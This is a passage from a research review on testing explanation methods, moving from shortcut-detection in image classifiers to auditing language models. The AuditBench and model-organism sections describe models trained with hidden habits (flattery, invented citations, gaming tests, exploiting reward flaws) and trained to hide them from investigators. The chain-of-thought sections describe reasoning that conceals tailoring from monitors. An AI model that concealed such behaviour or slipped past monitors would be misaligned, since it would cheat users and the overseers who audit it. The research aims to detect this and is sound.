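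People who saw concepts did much worse than chance, so they weren't guessing. About 81% of them called the background relevant, while only 32% called the colour relevant. Many had expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently. However, colour, shape and posture all occupy the same pixels, so highlighting the animal can't show which of them matters. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) also reports that uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting a model's decisions. Its experiments involved 1,150 people, and one used a deliberately biased husky-or-wolf classifier.

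Sixt and colleagues removed 48 people after reading their written answers: 9 from the grid group, 18 from the counterfactual group and 21 from the concept group. Excluding people after they have seen the explanations is risky. But those removed had apparently misunderstood the task or copied and pasted their answers, so keeping them would probably have lowered the counterfactual and concept groups' scores more than the grid group's. The exclusions are therefore unlikely to be why counterfactuals failed to beat the grid.

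Many participants expected a relevant attribute to fit every image. One argued that colour couldn't matter because there were blue animals of both kinds. Most people who reasoned this way missed the colour bias, whichever explanation they saw. A better explanation method may not fix that, but a tutorial on probabilistic cues might.

### When nobody knows what to look for

Sixt and colleagues gave participants a list of five attributes, including the biased ones. An engineer who receives a finished model has no such list and must think of a possible flaw, such as reliance on a hospital tag, before checking for it. Adebayo and colleagues designed their tests to address this problem.

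The experiments used X-rays of hands (from which a network estimates the stage of bone development), X-rays of knees with arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. Each experiment added one of three shortcuts to the images: a small text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag "MGH" marked children who had not reached puberty.

Their measures compare heatmaps from flawed models, which rely on a shortcut, with heatmaps from normal models:

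| Measure | What it compares | What a high value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal | The flawed model's heatmap for images with the shortcut, and a map of the shortcut itself | The heatmap exposes the shortcut if the user has the right images |
| Cause for concern | Both models' heatmaps for images without the shortcut | A user without such images has little chance of noticing the flaw |
| False alarm | Both models' heatmaps for images with the shortcut | A normal model can look flawed |

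They compared pairs of heatmaps using a standard index of visual similarity, which is 1 for identical images. They describe values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

The four heatmap methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 on the known-signal measure when the flaw was a tag on hand X-rays, so the heatmaps highlighted the tag. They scored only 0.13 to 0.21 when it was a blurred background. Guided backpropagation, which keeps only the positive signals as it works backwards through the network, scored highest for the tag and lowest for the blur.

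False alarms were a serious problem. In another comparison, Adebayo and colleagues measured how well a normal model's heatmap matched the location of the tag. For the dog photographs, the simplest gradient method's heatmaps matched the tag at least as closely with the normal model, which ignored the tag (a score of 0.76), as with the flawed one (0.71).

The cause-for-concern results are harder to interpret. Three of the four methods scored 0.35 to 0.39 for tagged hand X-rays, which counts as weak similarity, so the two models' heatmaps for ordinary images looked different. A user normally couldn't use this difference to detect the flaw, because they would have only one model to inspect and wouldn't know what a normal model's heatmaps look like. Two normal models might also differ this much just because they started training from different random weights, and none of the measures compares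 two normal models.

The other kinds of explanation also depended on the user suspecting the right thing. TCAV, a concept-based method, requires the user to collect images of a concept, such as hospital tags. It then tests how sensitive the score for a class is to that concept. It detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not on the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist, the results for flawed and normal models did not differ significantly.

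Influence functions rank the training images by how much each one affects the model's error on a given test image. An attentive user could spot the flaw if both the test image and the top-ranked training images have tags, but the user has to choose a tagged test image first. A common quality score for these rankings is the share of top-ranked images from the same class as the test image. This score improved when the model relied on a shortcut.

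### Warned and unwarned users

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The participants ranged from 30 machine-learning researchers to 52 people with no familiarity with the field. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts and told the other group nothing. The median ratings were:

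| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (predictions only) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw heatmaps or TCAV rated the flawed model one point lower than the normal one, while people who saw only predictions rated both the same. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods led people to reject the flawed model without a warning, and that only TCAV did with one. This is true if rejection means a median rating below 3, but it understates the effect of the explanations.

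The warning also didn't widen this gap. People using TCAV rated both models one point lower when warned, so the warning may have made them more suspicious in general without helping them tell the models apart. However, medians on a five-point scale are crude, and people who were warned but had no explanations rated the flawed model higher than the normal one, which is probably noise.

The question is another weakness. When Sixt and colleagues asked a similar question in pilot studies, participants considered a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. A rating of 3 could therefore come from someone who missed the shortcut or from someone who saw it and didn't mind. Adebayo and colleagues also asked people for their reasons, which can help separate these cases, but a direct question about what the model relies on would be a better main measure.

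### Signals that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that the measures used by Adebayo and colleagues are hard to interpret and can't compare different kinds of explanation. To demonstrate this, they scored artificial heatmaps on the known-signal measure. A heatmap that highlighted exactly the right region scored 1.000, while one of pure noise scored 0.965.

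Their alternative replaces the human user with a second classifier, which predicts whether an explanation came from a flawed model or a clean one. The score is the share of correct predictions, so 50% means that the explanations didn't help the classifier. In theory, a perfect classifier's average error, in bits, would be 1 − D, where D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the distributions of explanations from flawed and clean models. D is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they don't overlap. Real classifiers fell short of this, so Cardozo and colleagues reported accuracy instead.

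The researchers trained 100 flawed and 100 clean models for each of three shortcuts: a small square in the corner, a stripe, and noise over the whole image. The second classifier learned from the explanations of 70 models of each kind and then judged explanations from the other 30. Using many models prevents the classifier from succeeding just because two particular networks differ. The images came from dSprites and 3dshapes, two collections of simple computer-drawn shapes.

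| Explanation | Correct guesses, dSprites | Correct guesses, 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (integrated gradients) | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training images | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

The classifier was often right even when the heatmaps came from images that didn't contain the shortcut and didn't belong to its class. Its accuracy on these heatmaps was 59–69% for dSprites and at least 98% for 3dshapes. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in these 3dshapes heatmaps that would let a person recognize that the model was flawed.

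The two papers address different questions, though they seem to disagree about whether explanations can reveal unknown shortcuts. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether a person with one model and no prior knowledge would notice a flaw, while Cardozo and colleagues tested whether the explanations contain any trace of it. Cardozo and colleagues' classifier was trained on explanations from 140 labelled models, half of which had the shortcut it had to detect, so the shortcut wasn't unknown in the way a hospital tag is to an engineer. A better test would train the classifier on models with stripe and square shortcuts, then test it on models with a noise shortcut.

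The images also differed, and a trace that is easy to detect in drawings of simple shapes may be much weaker in X-rays. The results are still useful to tool designers because they suggest that part of the problem is how explanations present the information. But they give no reason to expect that people looking at an ordinary heatmap will find a shortcut they haven't been told about.

### Letting software search for the shortcut

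Several groups have tried to develop methods that don't require the user to already suspect the right flaw. ACE, an early attempt, cuts images into segments and tests groups of similar segments as concepts. When Adebayo and colleagues tried this approach, the software isolated the tag in only 25% of the images and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, gave the job to an AI agent. The agent proposes a hypothesis, for example that a model recognizes vases by the flowers in them, and tests it by generating or editing images. If the model's responses to the new images don't fit the hypothesis, the agent starts another round. Like the people who saw the grid of animals, it relies on the model's inputs and outputs, but it can also make new images.

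To test the agent, Li and colleagues built 130 models with known flaws. Each combines an object detector with a second program that checks for an attribute, such as a beach in the background, and lowers the detector's score if the attribute is missing. Because the flaw is built in, there is less doubt that the model has it. But the flaw is in the second program, not the detector, so tests on these models can't show how well a method finds shortcuts that a network learned in training.

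For classifiers with a strong flaw, a language model rated the agent's descriptions as more accurate than those of three simpler methods about 60% of the time. This is a modest advantage, since 50% would mean no difference. In ten extra classifiers with two planted attributes each, the agent found both attributes in 80% of those that required both, but in only 20% of those where either was enough. It probably stopped searching once it had found one. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now several generations old, so a current model might do better.

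False alarms remain a problem for methods that read a network's internal activity. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained ten skin-cancer classifiers, pasting the view through a microscope lens onto a share of the melanoma training images that ranged from 0 to 90% across classifiers. They then tested the classifier trained without this artifact on images in which the artifact appeared mostly with melanoma. The artifact's correct importance was zero, but a linear probe, which checks whether a concept can be read from the network's activity, gave it up to 12% of the total importance. The network had learned to recognize melanoma, which was enough to predict the artifact in these images.

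Scores based on concept vectors, the technique behind TCAV, were also too high, although Adebayo and colleagues had found few false alarms with TCAV. Rane and colleagues propose ICON, which estimates how much of the variation in the network's activity each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the diagnosis. ICON attributed less than 1% of the variation to the artifact in the last two layers of the clean classifier, and up to 43% in the final layer of the flawed ones. It still needs a list of concepts, but it reports how much of the activity the list leaves unexplained, which can help the user notice that something is missing.

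### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

Some planted flaws closely resemble natural ones. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a classifier that recognized horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, and another that detected pneumonia from hospital-specific markers on X-rays. A pasted tag imitates both well. The paper also mentions classifiers that detected cancer from the way a laboratory had stained the tissue. The staining affects the whole image, so it is more like the blur that heatmaps failed to reveal.

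Newer tests are meant to cover this range. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) plants a coloured square in the corner, a background correlated with the class, or a colour cast over the whole picture, each modelled on a bias found in real data. But a natural shortcut can look as if it belongs in the picture. *DEXTER* (2025) describes a classifier for dog sleds in which none of the five most important features included a sled. A person who saw those features highlighted would have to notice that the sled was missing, which is harder than noticing a strange tag.

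Natural shortcuts are also less uniform than a pasted tag, which usually looks the same every time. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) addresses the problem that a model's reliance on shortcuts can vary from image to image. Delzer and Bender tested a tool that groups similar heatmaps to find a model's different strategies. The tool performed poorly when the features were complex or when very few images lacked the shortcut.

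Planted flaws may also be stronger than many natural ones. One well-known natural shortcut comes from coloured patches that appear next to skin lesions in photographs of benign cases. *S²COPE* (2026) reports a system that produced descriptions such as "orange circular marker" without anyone naming the patches. When the researchers inserted a patch into images of malignant lesions that the classifier had got right, 74.9% of its answers became wrong. This is nearly the same calculation as the spurious score, and the result is below the 0.85 that Adebayo and colleagues required, so this shortcut would have been too weak for their experiment.

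As with the cartoon birds, a method's failure is therefore more informative than its success. If people can't use a method to find a plain tag, they are unlikely to find a subtle difference in staining with it. Sixt and colleagues expect a method that can't separate an animal's colour from its shape to struggle also with photographs in which two features occupy the same place.

Researchers can also test explanations on natural flaws by finding a suspected shortcut in an existing model and changing it to see whether the output changes. Li and colleagues did this with the object detector YOLOv8 and found that it relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. But these tests only confirm shortcuts that a method has found. To measure how many it misses, researchers need a model whose flaws are known, and so far they have mostly had to plant those flaws themselves.

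## Language models with known mechanisms or planted behaviour

Pasting a tag onto X-rays can show what an image classifier relies on, but not how it computes its answer. Researchers can specify the whole computation of a small language model in advance. For larger models, they can train in a hidden behaviour and have investigators look for it, or put a hint in the prompt and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it.

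Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and passes it through two alternating kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers transform the information at each position separately. Both kinds of layer read from and write to a shared memory called the residual stream.

### Compiling a program into a network

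Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One of their programs computes, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are x. For the text "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

The compiler first represents the program as a graph of two operations: marking every x, and averaging the marks up to each position. It works out which values each operation can produce, then uses hand-designed building blocks to translate the marking into an MLP layer and the averaging into an attention layer. Finally, it orders the layers so that each operation comes after those it depends on, gives each quantity its own part of the residual stream, and writes out the weights.

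The finished network stores 14 numbers at each position. Twelve describe the input, one marks whether the letter is an x, and one holds the running share. Attention and MLP layers have to alternate, so the network also has an attention layer at the start and an MLP layer at the end that do nothing, and an explanation tool is wrong if it gives either of them credit.

Unlike ordinary networks, compiled networks have mostly zero weights and give every quantity its own dimensions. Ordinary networks seem to squeeze many features into fewer dimensions, which Lindner and colleagues tried to imitate by training compressed versions of compiled networks. The letter-counting network worked about as well with 6 numbers per position as with 14. A compressed network for sorting numbers was also almost perfectly accurate, but its internal values no longer matched the original's, with an average similarity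 of about 0.8 (1 would be a perfect match). It apparently stored each number's target position in a different way. Compression made the network more realistic, but the researchers no longer knew exactly how it worked.

They accept that nobody will ever compile a full language model this way, and recommend treating tests on compiled networks as a minimum requirement for a tool.

### Training a network to follow a known circuit

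In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers to follow known circuits. A circuit is the set of components and connections that carries out a task. Of the 86 models, 85 follow compiled programs, and the other follows a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had proposed for GPT-2, an early language model. This last model completes sentences about two people. For example, it should complete "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed an apple to" with "Mary".

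The training works by swapping internal values. The researchers run the program on one text, but replace the result of one step with the result it would have had for another text. They do the same to the matching component of the network, and penalize the network if its output differs from the program's. With this penalty alone, the network could still compute part of its output outside the circuit, so they also swap values in the components there and penalize any change in the output. For the 16 main networks, they continued training until both kinds of swap gave the right output every time on separate validation data.

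They then used these 16 networks to compare five methods that search for circuits automatically. Each method scores the connections in a network, and is judged by the probability that it scores a connection in the true circuit higher than one outside it. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which components it can switch off. A randomly chosen ACDC result would be better than a randomly chosen result from subnetwork probing about 74% of the time. Earlier comparisons, mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had found little difference between the two. ACDC was not significantly better than a version of attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of each intervention.

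Knowing the circuits made this comparison clearer, but the way the networks were trained may have affected which method did best. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks until they performed perfectly. Subnetwork probing depends on gradients, so it might do better on an ordinary network. The known circuits may also be incomplete. When the team set components to zero instead of swapping their values, some components outside the circuits also affected the output, though many researchers consider this kind of test unreliable.

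The weights of the trained networks are distributed much more like those of ordinary networks than compiled weights are, but the networks are still tiny and each performs only one task. Gupta and colleagues argue that this makes the benchmark a worst-case analysis, since a method that can't find the circuit here won't give faithful results on a large language model. This is plausible if the method fails because of its own flaws, but not if it fails because the gradients are unusually small.

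### Testing circuits in ordinary models

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), tested circuit-finding methods on four ordinary language models and one network with a known circuit. Nobody knows the true circuits of the ordinary models, so for them the benchmark measures whether a proposed circuit can do the task by itself.

To do this, the researchers give the model a sentence but set everything outside the circuit to the values it would have for an altered sentence with a different right answer. They measure how strongly the model prefers the original answer to the altered one, and call this m. The circuit's faithfulness is:

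f = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(whole model) − m(empty circuit))

Suppose m is 4 for the whole model and −4 when every component has the altered sentence's values. A circuit with an m of 2 then has a faithfulness of (2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.75. The researchers compute faithfulness for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. They report its average distance from 1, so 0 is the best score.

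This shows whether a circuit is enough to reproduce the behaviour, but not whether it includes everything the model uses. If a model has two routes that can each produce the right answer, a circuit containing only one of them can still have a faithfulness of 1.

Since Mueller and colleagues used the sentences about Mary and John for both kinds of test, we can compare the results directly:

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 (lower is better) | Qwen 2.5 (lower is better) |
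|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Swapping each connection in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Attribution patching, gradients averaged over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching, gradients averaged over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Swapping each connection in turn did worse than random on the known circuit but had the best score on GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it sometimes does badly because it is so slow that they could run it on only a few examples. Whatever the reason, this result is a problem for the worst-case argument, because someone who rejected the method after testing it on the known circuit would have missed the best method for GPT-2. However, only one network had a known circuit, so the comparison is weak evidence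 about how well the two kinds of test agree in general. The version of attribution patching that averages gradients over activations did well on all three networks, which is a better reason to trust it than any single score.

The benchmark also tests whether tools can find where a model stores a particular quantity. A model that adds 17 and 25 might store the carried 1 somewhere. If researchers replace this value with the one from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. No tool managed this reliably, and the results for one model, Gemma 2, were at chance. The tools may have failed to find the carried 1, or the model may add numbers in some other way. Researchers could tell which in a compiled network, because they would already know how it adds.

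Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool, did poorly on this part of the benchmark. They split a network's activity into many features, which people can often label. On easy science questions, the researchers tried to change Gemma 2's answer by swapping the features that stored it. Swapping had the predicted effect 70% of the time with autoencoder features and 82% with the network's raw units, averaged over layers. A method that learned directions specifically for this quantity reached 88%. The test only covers quantities that the researchers had thought of, so autoencoders may still be useful for finding unexpected ones.

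*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that later entries improved on these baseline results, finding circuits better by combining several methods and locating quantities much better by using nonlinear methods.

### Looking for a hidden habit

A company about to release a model may care more about whether the model has a harmful behaviour than about its circuits. To test whether tools help find such behaviours, researchers can train one into a model and give the model to investigators who don't know what the behaviour is.

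In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to have the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its developers reward it, then had four human teams look for that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found it. Four teams are too few to compare tools, and people can't repeat the test once they know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents replaced the human teams and also uncovered a model's hidden goal.

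AuditBench uses an agent in the same way, but with 56 target models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 14 habits into the language model Llama 3.3 70B, including flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety and secretly favouring Russia's interests. They trained each habit in two ways, using either 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it (mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones) or 40,000 documents that described it. Many of the models confessed when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to, either by having them imitate answers that revealed nothing or with a stronger method that also penalized confessions. Combining the habits with both pairs of methods gives the 56 models.

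The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model now more than a year old. It could chat with the target and usually had one extra tool. At the end, it made ten guesses about the habit, and another language model judged whether any was right. The researchers ran 16 investigations for every combination of target and tool, or 896 per tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Habit found |
|---|---|
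| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, in bulk | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, in bulk | 53.2% |
| Continuing a given start of an answer, in bulk | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools rely on the text a model writes rather than on the network's internals. A model trained to hide something in its answers may still reveal it in other kinds of text. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. When a tool made it write users' messages, it wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which led the investigator to discover the behaviour. In the bulk versions of the tools, another model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at once, so the investigator doesn't have to think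 of them.

Tools that use the network's internal activity helped only with some targets. For models trained on documents and with the weaker method of preventing confessions, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger method, they lowered it by more than 3 percentage points. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another network's activity in words, were among the best tools. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, but they helped a lot with one model that was biased against AI regulation. The investigator found this bias in 1 of 16 attempts without them, 8 of 16 with them, and 15 of 16 with either of two bulk prompting tools.

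Every target model has a planted behaviour to find, and the benchmark does not penalise wrong guesses. It therefore measures detection but not false alarms, which were a serious problem with heatmaps for image classifiers. An investigator who names ten possible faults, only one of them real, would pass this test but might not be much help to a company whose model has no faults.

### When good evidence doesn't help

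Sheshadri and colleagues also scored the tools without an investigator. In one test, a language model read all of a tool's output at once and made ten guesses about the habit. In another, a language model that had been told the habit judged whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it. Some tools did well on these tests but gave the investigator little or no help.

People and models can recognize evidence more easily when they know what it is evidence for. One target model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests. Someone who knew about the cheating would see the connection, but the investigator asked only general questions about puzzles and code.

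The investigator also used some tools badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the one-at-a-time version of raw text completion, it never tried it. With that version, it succeeded in only about 15% of runs on habits that the bulk version reliably revealed in models trained on documents.

Other tools distracted the investigator. One steered the model towards honesty by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, but this often made the model report faults it didn't have. The investigator then followed these false leads. On the easiest group of targets, this tool lowered the success rate by 11 points.

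Part of the gap may come from the test design. In the tests without an investigator, the sparse autoencoder's output came from a single prompt about the model's goal, while the investigator had to sort through output from 50 prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues also acknowledge that a stronger investigator might make better use of the same evidence. Even so, scoring a tool on its own is a poor substitute for testing it with the person or agent who will use it.

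### Whether deliberately trained models resemble ordinary ones

Training a model on one narrow habit can leave obvious traces in its internal activity, which may make the habit easier to find than one that developed during ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this problem, so they use several training recipes and distrust tools that work on only one of them, since nobody knows which recipe produces models most like future ones.

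Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, measured how much such training damages a model. They took 80 published models that other researchers had trained to follow hidden decision rules, such as when to buy a car. These models kept 85.7% of the original model's chat quality, but their written reasoning scored 46.7% on a scale where 100% means that a judge can't tell it from the original's. Wang and colleagues avoided much of this damage by training the same rules into fresh copies with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes one answer more likely relative to another instead of training the model to imitate a target answer.

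It also changed the assessment of at least one tool, the logit lens, which translates activity in a network's middle layers into the words the network would produce at that point. The lens's ability to reveal the rules tended to improve most in the models whose general knowledge and chat quality had improved most. A researcher who tested it only on the damaged models could therefore have underestimated it.

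Wang and colleagues then built their own medical models. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, or low doses for Asian patients. The training data also included cases without the relevant feature, so that the models learned to apply the bias only when it was present. DPO preserved more medical accuracy than imitation did. The researchers could preserve still more by averaging the weights of the trained and original models:

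new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

In one example, the age bias was about as strong at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, but too weak at 0.6 or below. As q fell, the model's medical accuracy and written reasoning became more like the original model's.

An AI investigator then examined 163 of these models. Among models with the racial bias, a tool that reads internal activity revealed more about the bias in those with higher medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). Among models with the gender bias, it revealed less in those with better chat quality (−0.40). Damage from training may therefore make a habit either easier or harder to find, so researchers can't correct for it just by assuming that their results are too optimistic. But these are only correlations, and something else about the training could explain both the damage and the visibility of the bias.

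Wang and colleagues also assume that a realistic model is one that resembles the original. This is reasonable for a narrow bias learned from medical data. But if a harmful behaviour emerges over months of ordinary training, much more of the model might change, and the model most similar to the original would then not be the most realistic test.

### Testing written reasoning with a hint

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An investigator who could only prompt the models with the medical biases did better when the models' reasoning mentioned the bias more often. If this reasoning is faithful, it is therefore an explanation that is easy to obtain.

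In the usual test, researchers ask a model a question with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. They don't know everything that led to the answer, but they know one thing the explanation should include. Anthropic tested reasoning models this way in 2025. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes another test, in which researchers change the reasoning itself, for example by cutting it short or inserting a mistake, to see whether the answer depends on the reasoning. It also cites a study in which three reasoning models were much more faithful than models without reasoning training, though that study used only one kind of hint.

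Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, updated the hint test for models that work as agents and read emails or files. They tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. In one of their 100 scenarios, a county board votes on resettling Afghan refugees, and the hint reveals whether the user is liberal or conservative. The hint was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material that implied them, such as emails or browsing history. It appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call the model had supposedly made. All the combinations of preference, source and format produced 5,000 prompts, plus 100 without a hint.

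Their measure is stricter than the usual one. The reasoning has to state a decision to tailor the answer to the user, so just mentioning the user's views doesn't count. If F is the share of answers that match the user's preference, and V is the share of those whose reasoning states this decision, then:

unstated adoption = F × (1 − V)

For example, if half of the answers match and 60% of those come with a stated decision, unstated adoption is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%.

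All 15 models stated the decision less often when the hint came from a tool than when it was in the user's message, and less often when they had to infer the preference than when it was explicit. Unstated adoption was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for hints from tools. Instructing the models to say where their information came from narrowed this gap for seven models and widened it for four. For some of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because unstated adoption rose for hints in the user's message.

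The strict measure may count some useful reasoning as unfaithful. If the reasoning notes that the user is conservative and then argues for a conservative answer, most readers would see that the user's politics influenced the answer. The rates also depend on which language model judges the reasoning. A second judge found more stated decisions for every model, though the main pattern was the same.

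A bigger problem is that a model can match the preference by coincidence. Every scenario appears with both preferences, so a model that ignored the hint but always took a side would match about half the time. The share of matches was between 43% and 58%, depending on the type of hint. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by using only cases in which the model gave no firm answer without the hint. But some of the remaining matches are probably coincidences, in which the model had not decided to follow the hint and so had no such decision to state. If models ignore hints from tools more often, this could explain part of the gap.

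The researchers also tested whether the reasoning helps someone monitoring the model. They had another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, judge how far each answer was tailored to the user, with and without access to the reasoning, which is equivalent to comparing an explanation with a prediction-only arm. With the reasoning, the monitor ranked a tailored answer above an untailored one 71% to 73% of the time. The reasoning added only 1 to 2 percentage points to this rate for hints in the user's message, and had no detectable effect for hints from tools. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained 2 to 3 points from the reasoning with every type of hint. Most of what either monitor could detect was apparently evident from the answer itself.

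Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for it in ordinary questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and argues differently each time. For example, it might say yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse. Reasoning models did better than others but were not entirely faithful. Such contradictions are more natural evidence than responses to a planted hint, but they don't show what the reasoning left out.

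## Ordinary people deciding with AI advice

Written reasoning added little to what another language model could already infer from an answer, but it might help people more. Most experiments on how explanations affect people's decisions use ordinary volunteers, who answer questions that need no special training, such as whether a review is positive or which exit leads out of a maze.

One reason is that volunteers are easy to find. Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people online, whereas the X-ray study by Cohen and colleagues had two radiologists. The questions also have definite answers, so researchers can score decisions without a panel of experts.

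Researchers can also vary how much work it takes to check the AI's answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* partly because a bigger maze takes longer to solve but requires no extra knowledge. Each maze had four possible exits, so someone guessing at random would agree with a wrong AI answer 25% of the time, compared with 50% if there were two options. The lower rate makes overreliance easier to distinguish from guessing.

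### Explanations that make people agree

Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, to avoid the problem in Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, where simply agreeing with the AI raised accuracy. Their participants judged 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews, or answered 20 logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The AI was right on 84% of the reviews in each set and 65% of the logic questions. In pilot studies, people without help had scored 87% on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the logic questions.

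Each group had about 100 people. One group worked without the AI, another saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the rest also saw explanations. For reviews, the explanations highlighted the words that supported the AI's answer, or the words that supported each of the two possible answers. An adaptive version showed both sides only when the AI was less confident. For the LSAT, no automated method produced reasonable explanations, so a researcher wrote short arguments based on a test-preparation book.

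On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw highlights for its answer scored 88%. On all three tasks, people with AI help scored higher than people or the AI alone, but adding an explanation never significantly improved scores over showing only the answer and confidence. For beer reviews, the scores varied so little that the study can rule out these highlights adding more than about 1 percentage point.

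The averages combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. But on book reviews, highlights improved performance by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could spot those mistakes themselves. Each set of reviews contained only eight AI mistakes, and the LSAT set contained seven, so one or two unusual questions could have caused this exception.

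The AI's confidence was also hard to improve on as a guide to which of its answers were wrong. In each set of reviews, seven of its eight mistakes were among the 25 answers it was less confident about. Someone who read those 25 reviews carefully and accepted the other answers would have missed only one mistake per set.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit of being right. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance only if it makes checking the AI much easier than solving the problem. Reading and judging an argument about an LSAT question may take as much effort as answering the question.

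In the maze experiments, the AI suggested an exit, and some participants also saw a highlighted path to it. If the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. The mazes measured 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares.

In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted path reduced overreliance in large mazes but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. The reported effect seems to be in log-odds. If so, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion in large mazes were almost six times as high without the path, with a plausible range of 2.4 to 16 times. The range is wide partly because each person saw only three wrong suggestions in the large mazes.

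The researchers then replaced the highlighted path with written directions, such as "left, up, right". The directions contained the same information but were tedious to follow, and they reduced overreliance no more than showing the answer alone. In another version, the highlighted path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion.

A further experiment measured how much people valued the explanations. Participants chose between solving a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation for fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the lower payment to find where participants had no preference between the two. Participants gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted path than for written directions.

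Unlike real explanations, these always showed whether the AI was right, because the path was valid when the exit was correct and broken when it wasn't. The team had started with a different task, in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages with the AI's answer highlighted. They stopped two preregistered experiments early because the effects didn't seem large, and later switched to mazes. They suspect that highlighting saved little effort because people could skim even five paragraphs quickly. This is plausible and fits their theory, but the positive results still come from a task they chose after another had failed to show the effect.

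### The verification argument

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. They compare this to checking that a network's points have been coloured with three colours so that no two connected points match, which is quick even when finding such a colouring can take a very long time.

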